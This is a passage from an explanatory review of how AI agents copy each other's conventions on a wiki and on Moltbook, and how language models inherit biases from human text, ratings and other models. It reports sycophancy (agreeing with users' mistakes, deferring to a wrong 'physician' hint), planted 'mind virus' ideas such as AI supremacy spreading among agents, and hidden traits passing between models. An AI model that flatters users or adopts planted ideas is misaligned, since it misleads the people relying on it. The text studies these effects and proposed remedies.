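The agents built their usernames from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". They were free to choose any name, but the 1,201 names contained only 256 different pieces. If two of the last ten names included "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The last thirty names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the thirty before them. Pieces went in and out of fashion within days, with "Watcher" common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June.

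To study phrasing, the researchers picked 17 conventions, each with two competing forms. Agents had coined some of the forms on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of questions. Others were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", or typing habits, such as writing 1,234 or 1234. The first time an agent used a convention, its chance of choosing a form rose almost as fast as that form's share on the page, with a slope of 0.94 for the coined names, 0.86 for the typing habits and 0.79 for the near-synonyms. In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common among the last thirty uses across the wiki. Agents chose the form more common on the page in 72 percent of these cases.

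Writing therefore tended to be similar within a page but different between pages, much like customs in neighbouring villages. Unbiased copying tends to erase such differences, but the pages could stay different because agents copied mainly from the page in front of them. The differences also had to last only as long as agents were writing on a page, typically about an hour, whereas differences between villages have to last for generations.

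### Models without prestige or quality

De Marzo and colleagues then tested how much of this pattern simple copying could reproduce. In their model of where agents write, a newcomer starts a new page 26 percent of the time. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page. This adds another recent edit to that page, which makes the next newcomer more likely to pick it. No page in the model was better or more respected than any other, yet 2.8 percent of them attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1 percent on the wiki.

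In the model of names, a newcomer builds its name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93 percent chance of copying from one of the last thirty names and a 7 percent chance of inventing a new one. The most common piece appeared in 477 names in the model and 432 on the wiki. The researchers chose the 7 percent partly to reproduce this number, so it is better evidence for the model that it also came close to the frequencies of the less common pieces.

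These models show that the agents could have produced the pattern without judging quality, but the agents may still have judged it. An agent with a deadline has a good reason to prefer a page that others are using right now, and that preference would look the same as picking a recent edit at random.

The model of phrasing adds the agents' own habits. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, an agent writes A with probability

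P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A even when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B even when it sees only A. For example, agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 percent of the time. μ_A + μ_B averaged 28 percent for typing habits but 9 percent for coined names, because a model is unlikely to produce an invented term it hasn't seen.

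Even a modest habit can undo a convention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ_A is 20 percent, μ_B is 5 percent, and everyone starts with B. The first batch of newcomers uses A 20 percent of the time. If each later batch copies only from the one before it, A's share rises to 35 percent in the second batch and eventually settles at 80 percent. When μ_A and μ_B are both close to zero, nothing pulls the population back to a particular share, so the result depends on who happened to write first.

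De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes early, or while few others are writing, could steer such a population, including by making false claims about the right answer. But the forms they measured were harmless, such as "#4" instead of "R4", and a shared vocabulary made the notes easier for later agents to read. Agents may be harder to sway when more is at stake. In the laboratory study *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues planted ideas designed to spread through small teams of agents. Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over humans, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, though some models still adopted the harmful ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

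### When copying locks a group in

The wiki agents copied roughly in proportion to what they could see, while many of the agents in the majority-following experiments sided with the majority more often than that. To compare the two, let p be the share of agents that hold an opinion. If a model has no preference of its own (h = 0), the laboratory curve becomes

P = ½[tanh(β(2p − 1)) + 1]

The slope of this curve is β/cosh²(β(2p − 1)). At an even split, 2p − 1 is zero and cosh(0) is 1, so the slope is β. An agent with a β of 1 therefore responds to a very small majority in proportion to its size. An agent is a conformist only if its β is above 1, not merely positive.

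| How agents choose | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Chance of joining an 80% majority | What happens in a large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exact proportion | 60% | 80% | Shares stay where they are, apart from chance |
| In proportion, with a 5% floor for each form | 59% | 77% | The group slowly returns to an even split |
| Laboratory curve, β = 1 | 60% | 77% | The group slowly returns to an even split |
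| Laboratory curve, β = 2 | 69% | 92% | About 98% end up on the side that started ahead |

Under exact proportional copying, early accidents can determine which form wins, as in the music-market experiment. In a closed group without habits, a form that 10 percent of agents use has a 10 percent chance of eventually replacing its rival. With a β of 2, it would almost always shrink to about 2 percent. Unlike conformists, proportional copiers have no tipping point, so even a small push can move them toward either form.

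Proportional copying also doesn't protect a common but harmful practice the way conformity can. The kind of copying found on the wiki could therefore sustain such a practice for long only if the harm didn't make agents less likely to copy it, or if the model's own habits kept producing it.

The two settings differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Agents in the laboratory only had to respond to a list of opinions, so the majority was hard to miss, whereas a wiki agent picked up a spelling while it was busy with a test. The laboratory models also ran with little randomness, which makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently and could turn a slight preference into near certainty. However, De Marzo and colleagues tried several randomness settings in those experiments and found no significant difference.

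An agent may copy a spelling from one note but need more support before it accepts a claim. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs spread further among agents in tight clusters than among agents with random connections, which is typical of ideas that people adopt only after hearing them from several others.

Some of the contrast could also come from how the researchers measured copying on the wiki. They knew what was on the page, but not what the agent had read. If conformist agents sometimes based their choice on a different page, their choices would look partly random, making the measured slope too low. Slopes just below 1 therefore don't rule out a conformist bias.

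### Copying or common instructions

The agents came from the same company's tests and received similar instructions, so they might have written similar notes without reading each other's. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, checked the first notes of 1,140 usernames for labels such as "R4". When such a label was already on the page, 92.4 percent of newcomers used one, compared with 36.0 percent when there was none.

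The gap fits copying, but 36 percent is high for a label that agents supposedly coined on the wiki. In all, 249 newcomers used a label on a page that had none, and 233 of them had just created the page. They might have seen a label elsewhere on the wiki, or their shared training and instructions might have led them to the same abbreviation.

Lütje also obtained the wiki's log of page requests. Newcomers who had requested a page with a label were 24 percentage points more likely to use one, which at first looked like evidence that the labels spread through reading. After Lütje excluded the page that each newcomer went on to edit, the gap fell to about 4 points, which could be chance, and Lütje withdrew the interpretation. The smaller gap doesn't refute De Marzo and colleagues, because they think most of the copying happened on the excluded pages. But a request doesn't show that the agent received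 the text or was influenced by it.

Page names are a clearer example of agreement that may not have needed copying. Four agents proposed schemes for naming pages, but none of the schemes lasted five hours. A pattern that nobody had proposed caught on instead. It combined details that every agent had in its instructions, such as the topic and the round, so agents could arrive at the same name separately. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a town might both go to the main station. Researchers could measure how much the agents copy by running their own wiki, changing the wording on randomly chosen pages, and seeing what newcomers write.

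### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. As on Reddit, the human site it resembles, a few posts attracted a large share of the comments, and interest in a post faded quickly. On Reddit, upvotes increase roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. Copying could explain the unequal attention, but so could differences between the posts or the way the site ranked them.

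It is also unclear how much of this was the agents' own behaviour. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Two agents may sound alike because their owners gave them similar instructions.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to identify human involvement on Moltbook from the timing of posts. Agents there normally run at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. None of six widely shared phenomena clearly began with an autonomous agent. The method can misclassify individual agents, since a technical fault also makes posting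 irregular. Still, the talk of machine consciousness and a new religion that made Moltbook famous is poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

Studies conflict on whether Moltbook's agents change in response to each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared what agents posted before and after they commented on someone else's post. On average, the agents' posts didn't become more like the one they had commented on. The agents' posts also didn't become more like their own most upvoted posts. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and converged on the norms of their communities.

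A community's posts can become more alike even if none of its members change. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities over 100 days. The communities' vocabularies grew further apart, and in some communities the posts became more alike, but long-standing members didn't become more similar to each other. Newcomers already wrote much like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. A town can similarly become more religious because devout families move in and others leave, without anyone converting.

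The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. An agent could keep its favourite subjects while adopting a community's usual way of replying. That would also help to reconcile the Moltbook findings with those from the wiki, where the evidence of copying concerns page choices, names and wording rather than opinions. Moltbook's agents also had personalities written by many different owners, which may have given them stronger habits of their own.

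## What AI models take over from human text and ratings

The agents on the wiki copied what they saw there, but a language model gets most of its habits from training, where it can acquire them in three ways. It learns to predict human text, developers reward it for answers that people rate highly, and it often trains on text that other models wrote.

### Predicting what people write

In the first stage of training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. It then receives a penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to the word that really came next. Suppose that 60 of every 100 similar passages continue with "tea" and 40 with "coffee". If the model gives "tea" a probability q, its average penalty is

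−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6. If the model gave it 0.9, the average penalty would be 0.98. Training therefore pushes the model to match how often people write each word in that context, which amounts to unbiased copying.

A setting called temperature can change this when the model writes. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower one favours likelier words. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, and the model writes "tea" about 69 percent of the time. An option with a probability of 80 percent rises to 94 percent. This is conformist copying in the strict sense, about as strong as on the laboratory curve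 with β = 2. If a second model learned from the first one's output and wrote at the same temperature, it would choose "tea" 84 percent of the time, and a third model trained on the second's output would choose it 96 percent of the time.

This is only an illustration, because models trained to follow instructions often don't match the intended frequencies to begin with. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls when the prompt required an even spread. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) brought 12 models closer to the intended frequencies with extra training, though some became worse at arithmetic.

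Changing the temperature made little difference in the laboratory experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, so low temperature also doesn't explain why the agents followed majorities.

Training a model also differs from human copying in that the model learns from what people write rather than from what they do, and people write more about strange rituals than about ordinary breakfasts. The model also learns what text follows in each context, so it can continue a grandmother's defence of genital cutting as fluently as a doctor's warning against it, whereas a family has to choose whether to cut its daughter. A custom that is common in the training text therefore doesn't automatically become the model's advice.

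### Deference to names and titles

Human writing also records whom people respect, and a model can learn that too. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten recent articles from a leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names and one of four universities. Two of the universities were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and the other two were less famous ones in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. They ran every combination 50 times for each of five questions and, including some anonymous versions, collected 402,500 responses.

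An affiliation with a less famous university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields, ranging from 0.5 percent in the physical sciences to 1.7 percent in the social sciences. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, but the increase was barely statistically significant. The penalty for women, measured in rejections, was also 1.6 percentage points larger at the less famous universities than at the famous ones.

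These effects are small, and one could defend them. A well-funded laboratory may do more careful work, so affiliation can be informative. Howell and colleagues reply that the text was identical, so the university's name added nothing about the paper. That is true of their experiment, but the model had no information that the names were random. A reviewer can't tell from the text whether someone mislabelled the samples, and might reasonably treat the author's affiliation as weak evidence. The defence would need proof that, among papers that read equally well, those from famous universities are right more often.

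When the researchers asked a related model to invent 8,000 academic CVs, it gave tenure far more often to people at the prestigious universities, even though tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. The model's picture of academic careers was therefore not just an accurate summary of useful facts, which weakens the defence.

The audit used one fairly weak model and ten published articles, so it can't show how a current model would treat a borderline paper. Howell and colleagues also had no human reviewers judge the same manuscripts, so we don't know whether the model is more or less biased than the people it learned from. They do cite another audit that found a preference for highly ranked institutions in nine models.

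Titles had a much larger effect in Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. The researchers then added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong answer. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15 percent for Llama, 29 percent for Qwen and 34 percent for Gemma. The drop in accuracy was smaller with each step down the hierarchy, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. Nothing in the prompt ranked these people, so the models must have learned the ranking in training.

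A model that is right 60 percent of the time should usually defer to physicians who are right 90 percent of the time. The physicians in this experiment were always wrong, so the results don't show that deference does harm overall. But the models didn't always weigh the evidence. In one case, Gemma worked out step by step that a diabetic patient's bicarbonate would be low, as it had without the hint, and then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high. Joswin and colleagues conclude from measurements inside the models that the hint erases the correct answer. "Erases" seems too strong for this case, since Gemma had just written out the correct reasoning.

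Human prestige bias includes deferring to prestigious people on matters outside their expertise. Attributing a medical hint to a physician doesn't test this, so attributing it to a famous physicist would be a closer test. The hint also affects the model only while it stays in context, whereas a student who adopts a professor's mistake may believe it for years.

### Rewarding the answers people like

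After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with it. This is a little like success bias, the tendency to copy people who seem successful, except that the model repeats its own best-received attempts instead of copying others. An answer also counts as a success if people like it, even if it is wrong.

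Researchers have long suspected that training on human ratings produces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate agreement.

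The researchers took three collections of human ratings and kept the examples in which the user had made a claim. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public who compare models. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment gathered ratings from five countries to study differences in values. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In a check on 299 examples, its judgement of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92 percent of the time.

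Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the less agreeable answer | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
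| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which casts doubt on the idea that models simply learn to flatter from ratings. This conclusion fits two of the collections fairly well, but in Chatbot Arena the gap was largest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as when a user is wrong about a quarrel, where flattery could do real damage. The differences between the collections also suggest that the result depends on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

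The researchers examined the ratings but didn't train models on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy the ratings cause. Even a weak preference could matter, because training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. In a simple version, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores d points more than every answer that corrects it. If k is how hard the developers push the model toward high scores, then

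new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(kd)

Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If kd is 1, the rate rises to 40 percent, and if kd is 2, it rises to 65 percent. If corrections score higher instead and kd is −1, the rate falls to 8 percent. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake initially changes little, because there is little agreement to amplify.

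Shapira and colleagues then collected many questions in which the user suggested something false. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same ratings can therefore make a model more likely to correct some false suggestions and less likely to correct others.

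Models can also learn to agree with users from sources other than human raters, such as the AI judges that developers often use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test questions, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

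A short profile of the user, placed just before the question, had a larger effect. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's profile had this effect without any new training, so a developer who fixed the ratings would still have to monitor what the assistant remembers about its users.

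### Learning from other models

Models also increasingly learn from each other, sometimes by design and sometimes because their output is common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, mostly on sites that few other sites link to.

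A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait that the output never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every response that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, the answer was "cat" more often than before the training.

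Cloud and colleagues argued that the transfer happens because teacher and student start out as the same model, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer also depended on the wording around the task. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when it saw none. Without the training, the figure was 9 percent. The effect vanished when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on.

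Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer after retraining a whole model, though a much smaller one. They also found far weaker transfer between models with different starting numbers, training texts and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting numbers and the order of their training text, 19 percent of students did, with a typical increase of less than 1 point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger model families, while *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found as much transfer between separately trained models as between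 related ones. A shared origin probably helps a lot without being necessary.

This resembles over-imitation in that an unneeded trait comes along with a useful skill. But a child who taps a jar with a feather has watched an adult do it, whereas the student model never sees the teacher express a preference for cats. The transfer may be partly explained by the teacher's preference slightly changing how often it picks each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, one family of models kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer and another kept only 5 to 36 percent.

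Models that learn from model output can also lose variety. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses its rarer expressions and eventually writes text unlike the original. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this with the example of rolling a die ten times and building a new die from the results. There is about a one-in-six chance that no 2 comes up, and then the new die can never show one. A village founded by ten people can lose a rare custom in the same way, even if no one is biased against it.

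Later research found that models avoid this collapse if developers add each generation's output to the older data instead of replacing it, according to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, eight small models trained for five generations on a shared pool of each other's writing. None began to repeat itself, but common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, and late in a text the models often produced chains of loosely related words. When human text filled half of the pool, the models drifted in the same direction but were about 1.7 generations behind.

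Narrowing also occurs in ordinary training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through each stage. After training on worked solutions from two other models, its answers to the same question were 62 percent less varied in meaning. Further training on a broader mix of sources reduced the loss to 38 percent. Some of this loss was desirable because it removed wrong answers. But in creative writing, the trained models' stories were much more alike than the original model's, even though an AI judge nearly always preferred them.

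Human raters may add to this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour familiar-sounding text, which would make common phrasing even more common, much as conformity does. It isn't clear how uniform models have become. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble each other, and show that different prompts reliably produce more varied answers.

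### Who is harmed, and what developers can do

In most of these cases, the harm falls on someone other than the model. A scientist at Bridgewater State gets the lower score, and a patient gets the wrong advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to agreeable models became more certain of their views and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more eager to use the model again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more trust in such a model's competence and integrity.

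These biases are inherited, but they don't clearly harm the models that carry them. Training rewarded flattery, so a model that flatters isn't acting against its trained preference, and flattery may even help keep it in use. The medical models come closest to being harmed, because they did worse on their task with the hint than without it.

Developers can filter training data to counter these biases, and what they filter for makes a difference. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models on their own output for ten generations. The link between sentence structure and meaning stayed orderly when they kept the passages that another model could best summarise and answer questions about, but not when they kept the same number at random. But filters can't remove a bias they can't recognise. In the number experiments, the preference for cats passed to the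 student even though the filter had removed every word about them, so choosing a teacher unrelated to the student would probably be a better precaution.

Hiding authors' names is another option. Howell and colleagues argue that this is easier to do reliably with a model than with human reviewers, who often recognise a colleague's work. But GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers without seeing their names, until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

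Testing can show which models need correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same questions without a user profile. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent, so a high rate is evidently avoidable. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the simple example, a deduction of d would bring the model back to its original 20 percent if the developers could reliably detect false agreement.

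AI companies can also withdraw a model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. A company can make such a change for all its users at once, without persuading them one family at a time. But if many users prefer the flattering version, the company may lose some of them to a competitor whose model still flatters them.
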